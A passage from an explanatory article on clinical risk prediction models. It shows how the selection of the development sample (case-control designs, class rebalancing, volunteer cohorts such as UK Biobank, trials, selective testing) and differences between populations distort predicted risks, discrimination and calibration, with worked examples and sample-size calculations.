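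Steingrimsson and colleagues showed this in a simulation with one predictor and an outcome that rises along a curve. Their development data had a higher proportion of low predictor values than the target population. When fitted to those data, a model with the correct curve had an average squared error of 45.8 in the target population, almost all of it random scatter that no model could predict. A straight line had an error of 66.3. Giving more weight to the records that most resembled the target population reduced the line's error to 58.0 but slightly increased the curve's, to 46.2. Steingrimsson and colleagues think a real model is more likely than not to have the wrong form, so some similarity of case mix is worth having in practice.

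Coverage is also harder to achieve than a comparison of age ranges suggests, because the sample must cover combinations of predictor values. The six findings in T-MACS can combine in 64 ways, even without counting troponin, and some combinations will be rare in any dataset. Developers rely on the model's formula for those combinations. Ordinary logistic regression assumes that sweating adds the same amount to the log odds whether or not the patient is also vomiting, unless the developers include an interaction term.

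A team that can choose whom to recruit may do better with a sample that does not mirror the target population. If only 3% of the target patients are over 80, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 30 of them, too few to show how steeply risk rises at that age. Recruiting 200 patients over 80 would distort the case mix but improve predictions for that age group, provided the team recruits them without regard to their outcomes.

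### Selection on the outcome

When an outcome is rare, researchers often collect everyone who had it (the cases) and only some of those who did not (the controls). This design is called a case-control study. Suppose 10,000 people arrive with chest pain and 500 of them (5%) are having a heart attack. The team takes all 500 and a random 500 of the other 9,500. A patient with a heart attack is then 19 times as likely to enter the sample as a patient without one, so the odds of a heart attack in the sample are 19 times too high for every kind of patient.

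In logistic regression, multiplying all the odds by 19 adds ln 19, or 2.94, to the intercept and leaves the coefficients alone. The predictions are badly wrong:

| True risk | Risk predicted by the uncorrected model |
|---|---|
| 1% | 16% |
| 5% | 50% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 50% | 95% |

The c statistic does not change, so a team that checked only discrimination would not notice a problem. Calibration within the sample would also look fine, because half the people in it did have heart attacks.

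The repair is to subtract 2.94 from the intercept. A patient with a predicted risk of 50% has log odds of 0. After the subtraction the log odds are −2.94, the odds are exp(−2.94) = 0.053, and the risk is 0.053/1.053, or 5%. In general, if a fraction q of the sample and a fraction p of the target population have the outcome,

corrected intercept = fitted intercept − ln[ q(1 − p) / ((1 − q)p) ]

The team has to get p from a source other than the sample. If they mistakenly believed that 10% of arrivals had heart attacks, they would subtract only ln 9, or 2.20, and the patient whose true risk is 5% would get a predicted risk of 10%.

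Bareinboim and colleagues prove that this kind of outside information is necessary by constructing two different populations that would produce identical samples. For example, if half of the sampled patients with the same predictors have the outcome, they could come from a population where the risk is 50% and everyone is equally likely to enter the study, or from one where the risk is 5% and cases are 19 times as likely to enter. The odds ratio, which compares the odds of the outcome between two kinds of patient, can still be recovered from such a sample because the factor of 19 cancels. That suits a study of causes, but a doctor needs to know the patient's risk.

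The correction works only if the sampled cases are typical of all cases and the sampled non-cases are typical of all non-cases. If the team had compared patients in intensive care with healthy volunteers, the coefficients would be wrong as well.

### Class rebalancing

Developers sometimes create this problem themselves after collecting a good sample. If 4% of patients have the outcome, a program that predicts "no" for everybody is right 96% of the time. To keep an algorithm from missing the rare outcome, many developers change the data until half the records are cases. Some select on the outcome, either by deleting records without it (undersampling) or by duplicating records with it (oversampling). Others invent new cases by interpolating between real ones (SMOTE).

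Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, tried oversampling, undersampling and SMOTE on ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients in total, and tested the resulting models on data with the original balance. Discrimination did not improve. The c statistic typically changed by −0.002 with oversampling, −0.004 with undersampling and −0.01 with SMOTE. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the actual outcome, got worse with every method.

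One of the datasets covered 4,407 Danish patients with new chest pain, of whom 11.1% had obstructive coronary artery disease. Rebalancing the data so that half the patients have the disease should raise every patient's predicted log odds by ln(88.9/11.1), or 2.08. Andersen and colleagues report the calibration intercept, which is negative when a model overestimates risk. For logistic regression, it was 0.05 with the original data, −2.08 after oversampling, −2.12 after undersampling and −2.05 after SMOTE. The c statistic was 0.75 or 0.76 throughout. The rebalanced models were thus almost the same as the original, except that they overestimated risk, predicting about 50% for a patient whose risk was 11%.

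In that example, subtracting 2.08 from the intercept would undo most of the damage. SMOTE can do harm that is harder to reverse, because the synthetic cases may not resemble any real patient. In a dataset on undiagnosed diabetes, the model that one automated program built from the original data had a c statistic of 0.84 and a calibration slope of 0.98. After SMOTE, these fell to 0.73 and 0.17.

Rebalancing appeared to improve one model, a random forest (which averages many decision trees) for predicting low blood sugar in intensive care. Undersampling raised its c statistic from 0.88 to 0.91 but also made its Brier score about seven times as high. Andersen and colleagues tested only half-and-half rebalancing, so milder versions may do less harm. They also did not try every way of recalibrating the models afterwards.

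Researchers usually rebalance because a model for a rare outcome hardly ever predicts a risk above 50%, so it seems to miss nearly every case. That cut-off is arbitrary, and lowering it has the same benefit as rebalancing while leaving the predicted risks intact. In the coronary data, flagging everyone above 11% with the original model would pick out roughly the same patients as flagging everyone above 50% with the oversampled one.

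### Selection on both, or on something nobody recorded

If entry depends on the predictors and the outcome together, the ratio between the chances of entry with and without the outcome differs between kinds of patient, and the coefficients are biased. Suppose a study matches each patient who has the outcome with one patient of the same age who does not. Half the sample would have the outcome at every age, so age would seem unrelated to risk, even though risk in the earlier example rose from 2% at age 40 to 45% at age 80. Because the team designed the selection, they could still correct the model if they knew how common the outcome is at each age in the target population. They would adjust the odds by a different factor for each age.

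Usually nobody designed the way patients were selected for the sample. Suppose that a team wants a model for everyone who arrives at an emergency department with chest pain, but has records only of the patients whom doctors admitted. The doctors admit everyone who looks ill and one in ten of the others, but do not record how patients look. Suppose also that the risk of a heart attack is 32% for patients who look ill and 2% for those who do not, whether or not they are sweating. Of 10,000 sweating patients, 6,000 look ill, compared with 1,000 of 10,000 patients who are not sweating.

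| | Sweating | Not sweating |
|---|---|---|
| Arrivals | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Heart attacks among arrivals | 2,000 (20%) | 500 (5%) |
| Admitted | 6,400 | 1,900 |
| Heart attacks among the admitted | 1,928 (30%) | 338 (18%) |

A model built on the admitted patients would overestimate everyone's risk and underestimate how strongly sweating predicts a heart attack. Sweating multiplies the odds of a heart attack by 4.75 among arrivals, but by only 2 among admitted patients. This is because patients who were admitted without sweating had probably worried doctors in some other way. Among patients who were not sweating, only 10% of arrivals looked ill, compared with more than half of those admitted.

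Changing the intercept does not solve this. If the team learned that 12.5% of all arrivals have heart attacks and lowered the intercept until the average prediction matched, the model would predict a risk of 16% for sweating patients and 9% for the others, when the true risks are 20% and 5%.

The admission records alone give no sign of the problem, and the model might do very well in a fresh batch of admitted patients. Bareinboim and colleagues show what outside data would fix it. The team needs to record some further characteristic that accounts for the remaining link between selection and outcome, and to find out how common that characteristic is in the target population among patients with each combination of predictors. Here it would be whether the patient looks ill. The admission records would then give risks of 32% and 2%, which selection has not distorted, and a survey of arrivals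 would show that 10% of the non-sweating patients look ill. Their overall risk is

0.1 × 32% + 0.9 × 2% = 5%

and the same sum for sweating patients, with 60% looking ill, gives 20%. The survey would not need to follow anyone up to see who had a heart attack. But if the doctors had sent home every patient who looked well, the sample would contain no information about such patients' risks, and the method would fail.

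In this example the team knows what it is missing. In real data, doctors may refer or admit patients, and patients may agree to take part in a study, for several reasons, few of which appear in the records. Steingrimsson and colleagues warn that making two populations comparable may require many more characteristics than anyone would want in a prediction model. The same difficulty arises between settings. A general practitioner's patient and a hospital patient may have the same age, blood pressure and cholesterol, but the hospital patient was referred for a reason that these measurements may not capture.

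### Why a larger sample does not help

As in the football study, more records from the same source would reduce overfitting but not a mismatch with the target population, because the new records would be selected in the same way as the old ones.

In the chest-pain example, the team would observe a risk of about 18% among the 1,900 admitted patients who were not sweating. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 12% to 23% with 190 such patients, and from about 17.2% to 18.3% with 19,000. Both intervals exclude the true risk among arrivals, which is 5%, but the larger sample makes the wrong estimate look much more certain.

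Chiolero describes a real case of this, which statisticians call the big data paradox. In early 2021, a survey of American Facebook users collected about 250,000 responses a week on covid-19 vaccination. A simple random sample of that size would have had a margin of error of about 0.2 percentage points, but the survey overestimated uptake by 17 points compared with official figures. An online panel that followed good survey practice came close to the official figures with about 1,000 responses a week. The Facebook survey also did poorly at ranking the states and tracking changes over time, so analysts could not have corrected it by subtracting a constant. Estimating a single percentage is simpler than developing a prediction model, but a model's intercept depends on the same sort of quantity.

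More data help when they add people the sample lacked. A larger study that still included no one over 60 would leave the prediction for 80-year-olds at 27%, while adding a few hundred people in their seventies and eighties would let the team see that the line bends. Likewise, following up some of the patients whom the doctors sent home would improve the chest-pain model more than another 10,000 admission records would.

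## How should the development sample be drawn, and how do common data sources fall short?

A team that collects its own data can avoid most of these selection problems by recruiting everyone who meets the specification, at the moment when a doctor would use the model, and following all of them up. Most teams instead reuse data collected for another purpose, so they have to work out who is missing and how that will affect the predicted risks.

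### Recruiting everyone eligible at the moment of prediction

In the chest-pain example, research staff would use consecutive recruitment, enrolling every eligible adult when the first troponin result comes back and following them for 30 days whether or not the doctors admit them. If a busy department has too many eligible patients, staff can enrol a random selection, such as everyone who arrives on randomly chosen days. Both designs prevent staff from picking the patients they think would make good participants. Enrolling patients only when a research nurse is on duty is weaker, because people who arrive at night may be more ill than those who arrive during the day. Staff should also count the eligible patients who declined or whom they missed, and record basic facts such as age and troponin level, so that the team can see how the sample differs from everyone eligible.

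Predicted risks can also be distorted when a development sample includes the right kind of people at the wrong moment. Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and Brindle (2017), in *Development and validation of QRISK3 risk prediction algorithms*, developed QRISK3 from the records of 7.89 million people at 981 English general practices. *Determining cardiovascular risk in patients with unattributed chest pain* applied it to 374,917 general-practice patients whose doctors had just recorded chest pain without a known cause. The c statistic was 0.79, but the average predicted risk was about half the observed risk. Many of these patients could have been in QRISK3's development data at a time when they had no new chest pain. New pain that leads someone to see a doctor is itself a sign of higher risk, and QRISK3 does not use it as a predictor. A model for patients with new chest pain therefore needs a sample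 that starts when they report it.

A single hospital has one set of referral habits, one laboratory and one local population. A team developing a model for all of England would therefore choose several emergency departments that vary as the model's future users will, such as those in large teaching hospitals and small district ones, in richer and poorer areas. Relying on volunteers would tend to select research-minded hospitals. Within each hospital, the team should still recruit patients consecutively or at random.

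Pajouheshnia, Groenwold and colleagues (2019) note in *When and how to use data from randomised trials* that methodologists usually recommend collecting data specifically for a prognostic model, but that this is often too expensive. Researchers predicting a 10-year outcome would also have to wait a decade for the data, and treatment might have changed by then.

### Volunteer cohorts

UK Biobank invited 9.2 million people, and about 5.5% of them joined. van Alten, Domingue and colleagues (2024), in *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering*, compared the volunteers with census records of people eligible for an invitation. Only 4.4% of the volunteers reported poor health, compared with 9.3% of the people in the census records, even though the volunteers were about three and a half years older on average.

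Li, Dite and colleagues (2025), in *Cancer incidence inconsistency between UK Biobank participants and the population*, followed 466,163 participants without cancer for a median of 12 years and compared their diagnoses with national rates for people of the same age, sex and year of birth. They expected 52,840 cancers and found 47,535, a ratio of 0.90. Fifteen of the 25 cancers they examined were significantly less common than expected, with ratios from 0.43 to 0.93. Cancers of the lung, cervix, oesophagus, and head and neck were each more than 30% less common. Prostate cancer and melanoma were about 20% more common, perhaps because health-conscious volunteers have more blood tests and mole checks.

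A lung cancer model developed from these data with only age and sex as predictors would therefore predict risks more than 30% too low for the general population. Adding smoking as a predictor should reduce this error, since the volunteers had fewer lung cancers partly because fewer of them smoke, which is a difference in case mix. The ratios do not show how much of the error would remain.

Li and colleagues suggest using their ratios to adjust risks from UK Biobank to match national rates. A single correction for all cancers would be too crude, because the ratio was 0.87 in the least deprived quarter of participants and 0.97 in the most deprived. Dividing everyone's risk by 0.90 would leave risks about 3% too low in the least deprived quarter and about 8% too high in the most deprived, in relative terms.

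An unusually healthy sample can also make an accurate model look inaccurate. *Independent external validation and head-to-head comparison of guideline-recommended CVD risk prediction models* tested three cardiovascular models in UK Biobank and found that they tended to overestimate risk. Because UK Biobank volunteers are unusually healthy, this would happen even if the models were accurate for the general population.

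Another repair is the reweighting that exposed the biased associations described earlier. van Alten and colleagues calculated the weights from characteristics recorded in both UK Biobank and the census, including education, employment and self-reported health. The weights removed an average of 87% of the bias in one set of these associations, but they may not correct for reasons for volunteering that the census does not cover. Weighting also reduces precision, because a few heavily weighted people determine much of the result. The weighted cohort of 491,000 people was only as informative as a representative sample of about 157,000, or 32% of its size. UK Biobank is large enough to remain useful after that loss, but a cohort of 2,000 might not be.

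### Randomised trials

Trials have better data than most other sources. Trained staff measure the same things in the same way, committees check for gaps, and outcomes often go through a formal review. A trial's control group can also help with the problem of treatment described earlier. Because patients are assigned to it at random, a model developed in that group can estimate risk without the trial drug.

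Trial participants are less typical. Pajouheshnia and colleagues point out that trials often exclude patients who are frail or have several illnesses, for whom clinical decisions are often hardest, and that people who consent differ from people who do not. *Effect of antihypertensive medication reduction on short-term blood pressure control* found that frailer people and those with more conditions were under-represented in OPTiMISE, a trial of cutting back blood-pressure drugs in older adults, compared with ordinary primary care. The hospitals can also be unusual if the organisers invited only academic centres or clinicians with strong records.

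A model developed from trial data may underestimate risk in practice, because trial participants tend to be monitored more closely and may do better as a result. If the model has no predictor for frailty, it is also likely to underestimate risk in frail patients. Very careful measurement in the trial can also make predictions less accurate in practice. For example, if a specialist graded every scan, the coefficient for the scan may be too large for hospitals where a junior doctor reads it. Developers can check for some of these problems by comparing the trial's eligibility criteria, measurements and visit schedule with ordinary care.

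### Specialist hospitals

Researchers develop many prediction models in tertiary hospitals, but fewer than 5% of patients need such highly specialised care, according to *Targeted Development and Validation of Clinical Prediction Models in Secondary Care Settings* (van Maurik, Doodeman and colleagues, 2024). General hospitals may have more use for the models because they see a wider range of patients and have to decide quickly who needs more attention. The article cites a review of cardiovascular models in which 23 of 50 studies did not describe the model's intended population. In the studies that reported their setting, all the centres were tertiary or academic.

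One of those studies applied a specialist-hospital model in a general hospital, where it severely overestimated risk. The outcome was less common among the general-hospital patients, even though they were older and more often had diabetes and high blood pressure. Differences in these risk factors therefore cannot explain the error. A likely explanation is, again, that doctors refer patients for reasons that the predictors do not capture. Using such a model in a general hospital could lead to unnecessary tests and treatment.

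### Routine records and case-control data

Electronic records from general hospitals would fill this gap, and they include the frail patients and the non-volunteers whom other sources miss. They still leave out people who do not seek care. If patients go to a different hospital when they have the outcome, and nobody links the records, they will appear to have stayed well and the model will underestimate risk.

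The entries themselves can be misleading. Van Maurik and colleagues give the example of a note that reads "Hypertension: -", which could mean that the patient does not have high blood pressure or that nobody asked. They also describe a laboratory that changes the machine it uses to measure a thyroid hormone, which moves the normal range from 7–16 to 11–21 picomoles per litre. A result of 9 would be normal before the change and low after it, but the patient's record would not mention the new machine. They recommend involving a local clinician in the data extraction, checking that the dataset contains patients whom clinicians know should be there, and publishing how the team constructed each variable.

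Case-control data are attractive for rare diseases because they need fewer people and less time than cohorts. Their limitation is that researchers decide how common the outcome is in the sample, as the earlier heart attack example showed. Ten Haaf and Steyerberg (2016), in *Methods for individualized assessment of absolute risk in case-control studies*, consider prospective cohorts the best source for risk models and case-control studies less suitable unless they are nested in a cohort, where the number of people at risk is known. They discuss a lung cancer model from Montreal whose developers had no such cohort and instead weighted the controls by age and sex using the city's population data. The model's absolute risk estimates depend on those data and on whether the people who agreed to be controls were typical of the city.

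### Predictors that doctors measure only in some patients

Records that cover every patient can still produce a selected sample if the model needs a test that doctors order only for some of them. For example, one version of a widely used equation for kidney failure requires a urine albumin measurement, which doctors often request only for a particular reason. *Non-Invariance in Nested Prediction Models under Selective Predictor Availability* (Delord, 2026) examines what happens when developers use only the patients who had the test.

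The analysis compares a basic model, whose predictors are available for everyone, with a fuller model that adds the selectively measured test. As with selection into a study, selective testing causes no bias if the decision to test depends only on the basic predictors. It causes bias when doctors also respond to something outside the model that is related to the outcome, such as how ill the patient looks.

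Delord simulated both situations, using 1,000 datasets of 2,000 patients for each scenario, with about half the patients tested. In the first situation, the basic model fitted to tested patients predicted the risk of untested patients correctly on average. In the second, it overestimated their risk by about 5 percentage points. Knowing the untested patients' true test values would have removed only about half of this error, because the test result reflected only part of what had led doctors to order the test.

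The real example used 11,362 stays in intensive care. In 50.6% of them, doctors had measured lactate, which rises in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen, within the first 24 hours. In-hospital mortality was 18.4% with a lactate measurement and 10.3% without. Delord fitted a basic model to the measured patients, using age, sex, type of unit, heart rate, level of consciousness and four blood tests. Applied to the unmeasured patients, the model predicted an average risk of 12.3%. The basic predictors accounted for about 6 of the 8 percentage points between the two groups, and the model overestimated the unmeasured patients' risk by the other 2 (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 3.17).

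Developers often deal with missing tests by imputation, filling in plausible values based on patients who had the test. Imputation does not help here because the filled-in lactate values are typical of measured patients with the same basic predictors. An unmeasured patient therefore gets, on average, the risk of a measured one, which is the same error as in the basic model. The overestimate was 1.95 percentage points before imputation and 2.00 after, and users of the imputed dataset could no longer see that values had been missing.

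Delord proposes two main checks. Developers can check whether being tested depends on signs outside the model, as it did here on mechanical ventilation and blood gas sampling. They can also fit the basic model to tested patients and compare its average prediction for untested patients with what happened to them. If the two differ, Delord advises recalibrating the model separately in each group, because a single correction cannot fix errors that differ between them. This corrects the average risk in each group, but Delord leaves open how the error varies between low-risk and high-risk patients. If the test adds little, it may be simpler to leave it out and build the basic model from everyone. A team that recruits its own patients can order the test for all of them.

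### How precise will the predictions be for small groups?

Even a perfectly drawn sample may contain too few patients of some kinds. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *A decomposition of Fisher’s information to inform sample size*, give a way to work out in advance how precise each patient's predicted risk will be. For a logistic model,

variance of a patient's log odds = (x I⁻¹ xᵀ) / n

Here x is the patient's predictor values, n is the number of patients in the development sample, and I is Fisher's unit information matrix, which represents how much an average patient from the target population contributes to estimating the coefficients. To calculate I, the team needs to know how common each combination of predictor values is and to assume a rough version of the model, perhaps from an earlier study. The part in brackets does not depend on n, so the team can try different sample sizes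 in seconds.

One example is a model that predicts the two-year risk of a foot ulcer in people with diabetes. It has three yes-or-no predictors: loss of feeling in the foot, at least one missing foot pulse, and a previous ulcer or amputation.

log odds = −3.81 + 1.11 × loss of feeling + 0.70 × missing pulse + 1.95 × previous ulcer or amputation

For someone with all three, the log odds are −0.05, a risk of 49%. An older formula, which aims to limit overfitting and estimate the overall risk precisely, gives a minimum sample of 453 people. Only 2.1% of the population have all three signs, so such a sample would contain nine or ten of them. For this group, the part in brackets comes to about 91, and the calculation runs as follows:

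1. The variance is 91/453, or 0.20.
2. The standard error is the square root of 0.20, or 0.45.
3. The 95% interval for the log odds is −0.05 ± 1.96 × 0.45, or about −0.93 to 0.83.
4. Converted to risks, that is 28% to 70%.

An interval based only on the nine or ten people would be even wider, at about 21% to 77%. The model's interval of 28% to 70% is narrower because it also uses data from people with one or two of the signs. This assumes that each sign adds the same amount to the log odds whichever other signs are present. If that assumption is wrong, the model's interval is too narrow.

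Riley and colleagues calculate that 9,126 people would be needed for every group's interval to be no more than 10 percentage points wide. Whether such a large sample is worthwhile depends on the decision the model will inform. The developers of the original foot-ulcer model suggested preventive treatment above a risk of about 6%. The interval for people with all three signs, 28% to 70%, lies entirely above that threshold, so they would be treated anyway, and a sample of 453 people may be enough. If the threshold were 20%, precision would matter most for people with a previous ulcer or amputation and neither of the other signs, whose risk is 13%. Narrowing their interval to 15 percentage points would require 1,224 people.

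A second example uses a dataset on kidney injury in intensive care, in which 72% of patients were White, 8% Black and 2% Asian. A random sample of 511, the minimum for a model with nine predictors, would include about 40 Black and 13 Asian patients. Adding ethnicity as a predictor raises the minimum to 795. At that size, the average interval would be 13 percentage points wide for White patients and 35 for Asian patients. With 511 patients and no ethnicity in the model, the average width is 17 points for both groups. Equal widths do not mean the predictions are equally accurate. If Asian patients have a different risk from White patients with the same test results, a model without ethnicity will be wrong for at least one of the groups, and the intervals do not account for that error.

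In two further papers with the same title, Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) extend the method to outcomes that researchers follow over time, and Whittle, Riley and colleagues (2026) extend it to continuous outcomes such as birth weight.

### Proportional sampling and deliberate over-sampling

In a proportional sample, each group has the same share as in the target population. Consecutive recruitment produces one automatically, apart from chance and refusals. The alternative is to recruit extra people from small groups. In the foot-ulcer example, a team could arrange for half of its 453 participants to have had an ulcer or amputation, compared with 8.5% of the population. Applying the same formula to both designs gives:

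| Design, 453 people | People with all three signs | 95% interval for them (true risk 49%) | 95% interval for people with no signs (true risk 2.2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 9 or 10 | 28% to 70% | 1.1% to 4.3% |
| Half with a previous ulcer or amputation | about 56 | 38% to 60% | 1.0% to 4.6% |

Over-sampling nearly halves the width of the interval for the small group and reduces precision very little for the largest group. It does not bias the coefficients if the model has the right form, because the team selects on a predictor.

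Oversampling people with a previous ulcer or amputation does complicate other calculations. The outcome will be more common in this sample than in the population, and the c statistic will differ too. To estimate either for the whole population, the team has to restore the groups' true shares by giving each person with a previous ulcer or amputation a weight of 0.17 and everyone else a weight of 1.83. The weighted estimates from the 453 people are then only about as precise as those from a simple random sample of 270. The weights themselves can be trusted, since the team set the sampling rates. *Increasing Representativeness in the All of Us Cohort Using Inverse Probability Weighting* contrasts random samples, where weighting for the sampling rates keeps results valid for the target population, with volunteer cohorts such as the American *All of Us* programme, whose participants were not randomly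 selected.

Proportional sampling is safer when the model may have the wrong form, because the fitted model then depends on case mix, and when group membership will not be a predictor. Suppose a team over-samples an ethnic minority, leaves ethnicity out of the model, and the minority has a higher risk than other patients with the same predictor values. Unless the team weights the sample, the model would overestimate the average risk in the whole population. A team also cannot over-sample every small group at once.

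Over-sampling makes most sense for a rare group whose risk is close enough to the treatment threshold that a better estimate could change decisions. By that criterion, people with all three foot signs would not need over-sampling at a threshold of 6%.

### Why two samples of the same size can give different models

Two teams could recruit in the same way from the same hospitals and still develop different models, because the patients who arrive differ by chance. Many sample size calculations are designed only to achieve acceptable performance on average. In *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models*, Pavlou, Omar and Ambler (2025) simulated models for an outcome that affects 10% of patients, with a c statistic of 0.7. They chose sample sizes that gave a median calibration slope of 0.9, a common target. Only 54% of the models with four predictors had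 a slope between 0.85 and 1.15, compared with about 73% of those with 12 predictors.

Models with few predictors do worse because they need fewer patients to reach the target on average, and small samples vary more. Raising the figure for four predictors from 54% to 80% would require 2.7 times as many patients. With 18 or more predictors, the two targets required similar numbers of patients.

Shamsutdinova, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models*, call the stricter target an assurance criterion and provide software that searches for the smallest sample that meets it. Riley, Whittle and colleagues (2025), in *A general sample size framework*, use simulation to cover any kind of model, including machine learning. A team developing a model generates an artificial target population, draws many development samples from it, builds a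 model from each and examines how much the models vary. At the outset, the team also names any groups for which it wants to check fairness, even if those groups will not be used as predictors. The published version, *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm*, warns that the faster method based on Fisher's information works best when the sample and the number of outcomes are not small. The 453 people in the foot-ulcer example would have only about 27 ulcers, so their intervals are approximate.

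Missing data increase the required sample size further, because the usual calculations assume that every patient has a value for every predictor. *Incorporating Missing Data Considerations into Sample Size Calculations* (Martin, Bladon and colleagues, 2026) simulated data in which between 10% and 60% of patients lacked at least one value. In some scenarios, a model needed up to twice the minimum sample size to perform as well as one built from complete data.

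All these calculations assume that the development sample comes from the target population, so they leave out any error from sampling a different population. The kidney injury dataset contained 20,413 patients, enough to narrow the average interval to 2.7 percentage points. But all were in intensive care at one Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. For a patient in another hospital today, the true risk could lie well outside that interval.

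## Why does performance change from one population to another?

A model's formula stays the same when a hospital in another city adopts it, or when the original hospital is still using it ten years later. If its performance changes, the reason must lie in the patients, their care or the way staff record the data. Four things can differ:

- Case mix: predictor values are spread differently, but patients with the same values have the same risk as before.
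- Baseline risk: everyone's risk is higher, or everyone's is lower, than that of development patients with the same predictor values.
- Predictor-outcome relations: a predictor raises the risk by more or less than it did in the development data.
- Measurement: staff measure a predictor, or define the outcome, in another way.

*External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* (Riley, Ensor and colleagues, 2016) discusses all four causes, but uses "case mix" more broadly, to include treatment and how common the outcome is. The narrower meaning is more useful here, because each cause then has its own effect on discrimination and calibration.

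A hypothetical model makes these effects easy to compare. It predicts a rare outcome and gives every patient in the development population exactly the right risk. The log odds of the outcome in that population are normally distributed, with a mean of −4.6 (a risk of 1%) and a standard deviation, s, of 1. The middle 95% of patients therefore have risks between 0.14% and 6.7%.

### Case mix

Suppose a clinic uses the model for patients who are more alike, perhaps because it sees only people in their sixties. The mean log odds are still −4.6, but s is 0.5, so the middle 95% of risks run from 0.38% to 2.6%. Every prediction is still right, but the c statistic falls from 0.76 to 0.64 because the model has to rank people whose risks are close together.

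For a rare outcome and a correct model, the c statistic is about Φ(s/√2), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The reasoning goes as follows:

1. When risks are small, a patient's risk is almost the same as their odds, exp(L), where L is their log odds.
2. Patients therefore appear among those with the outcome in proportion to exp(L). Weighting a normal distribution in this way raises its mean by s² and leaves its standard deviation at s.
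3. Patients without the outcome are nearly the whole population, so the distribution of their log odds hardly changes.
4. If we draw one patient from each group, the difference between their log odds has a mean of s² and a standard deviation of s√2.
5. The c statistic is the probability that this difference is above zero, which is Φ(s²/(s√2)), or Φ(s/√2).

With s = 1 this gives Φ(0.71) = 0.76, and with s = 0.5 it gives Φ(0.35) = 0.64. A more varied population with s = 1.5 would raise the c statistic to 0.86. A lower c statistic is therefore not enough to show that a model's formula is wrong, although it does mean that the model is less help in telling the clinic's patients apart.

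The change in case mix does not affect calibration here only because this model predicts the correct risk for every patient. If the model had the wrong form, like the straight line that failed at age 80, a change in case mix could worsen calibration as well.

### Baseline risk

Now suppose that the case mix is the same as in development but everyone's odds are twice as high, perhaps because care is worse. The true log odds are all higher by ln 2, or 0.69, so the calibration slope is still 1. A patient with a predicted risk of 1% has a true risk of 2%, and one with a predicted risk of 6.7% has a true risk of 12.5%. The order of the patients has not changed, so the c statistic is still about 0.76. But the average predicted risk is 1.6%, while 3.1% of patients have the outcome. Adding 0.69 to the intercept would correct every prediction.

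Riley and colleagues attribute differences in baseline risk to standards of care, treatment, and how early doctors diagnose the disease. Where a screening programme finds a cancer early, for example, patients begin follow-up at an earlier stage and fewer die within a given time.

These differences can be large. Riley and colleagues describe a model for diagnosing deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that usually forms in the leg, which its developers tested in 12 studies with 10,014 patients. The ratio of predicted to actual cases averaged 1.02 across the studies, close to the ideal value of 1. However, the 95% prediction interval, the range expected to contain the ratio for a new population, ran from 0.38 to 2.72. For every 100 patients with a clot, the model might predict 38 in one population and 272 in another. The interval for the c statistic was much narrower, at 0.64 to 0.73, so a team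 that looked only at that measure would have missed most of the variation in performance. Differences in baseline risk may not be the only reason the ratio varied so much.

Populations can also appear to differ in baseline risk because they differ in characteristics that the model leaves out. Doctors use the Wells score to identify patients who are unlikely to have a deep vein thrombosis. Researchers developed the score in hospital outpatients, among whom 3% of the low-risk group had a clot. In primary care, 12% of the low-risk group had one, which is too many to rule the condition out. Riley and colleagues attribute this to a change in which patients doctors suspected of having a clot.

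### Predictor-outcome relations

A third new population has the original case mix, but all the predictors are half as strong. A patient with a predicted risk of 6.7% now has a true risk of 2.6%, and one with a predicted risk of 0.14% has a true risk of 0.38%. The c statistic is 0.64, the same as in the clinic with the narrower case mix, but the calibration slope is 0.5 here and 1 in the clinic. Changing the intercept would not help, because the high predictions are too high and the low ones too low.

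Every coefficient has weakened by the same factor, so halving the linear predictor's distance from its mean would correct this model's predictions. In practice, only some of the relations between predictors and the outcome change, so the model also ranks patients' risks incorrectly, which correcting the slope cannot fix.

One reason performance changes is that a predictor's effect often depends on other factors. Riley and colleagues give the example of a cancer biomarker whose effect varies with disease stage or treatment. If the developers leave out this interaction, the biomarker's coefficient reflects its average effect in their sample. A hospital with a different case mix, such as more late-stage patients, would need a different coefficient.

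The relation between a predictor and the outcome can also reverse. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, review a study that used chemical marks on DNA in the blood to predict which patients with Crohn's disease would respond to each of three drugs. The c statistics were 0.86 to 0.89 in the development data. In a separate group of patients in Oxford, two of the models scored 0.75, and the model for the drug adalimumab scored 0.25, which means that it ranked a patient who did not respond above one who did in three pairs out of four. Overfitting alone would normally bring a c statistic down towards 0.5 but not below it, so either some relations were reversed in Oxford or chance played a part. Baydili and colleagues point to treatment history, because the models did worse in patients who had already taken drugs of the same type as adalimumab.

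### Measurement of predictors and outcomes

Hospitals may use equipment from different manufacturers, take samples before surgery instead of after, or use different cut-offs for a "high" result. If a hospital's machine reads too high by the same amount for everyone, all the predictions shift in the same direction and the ranking of patients does not change, much as when baseline risk shifts.

Random errors in measuring predictors can worsen both discrimination and calibration. Suppose that staff in the new hospital measure the predictors less carefully than the developers did, adding random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the log odds that the model calculates. Some patients now have high predictions only because of an error, so the c statistic falls to 0.74 and the calibration slope to 0.8. If the new hospital measured the predictors more precisely than the developers did, the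 slope would rise above 1.

The table compares the five versions of the invented model. Its c statistics come from the rare-outcome approximation.

| Population | c statistic | Average predicted risk | Observed frequency | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 0.76 | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1 |
| Narrower case mix | 0.64 | 1.1% | 1.1% | 1 |
| Odds doubled for everyone | 0.76 | 1.6% | 3.1% | 1 |
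| Predictors half as strong | 0.64 | 1.6% | 1.1% | 0.5 |
| Noisier measurement | 0.74 | 1.8% | 1.6% | 0.8 |

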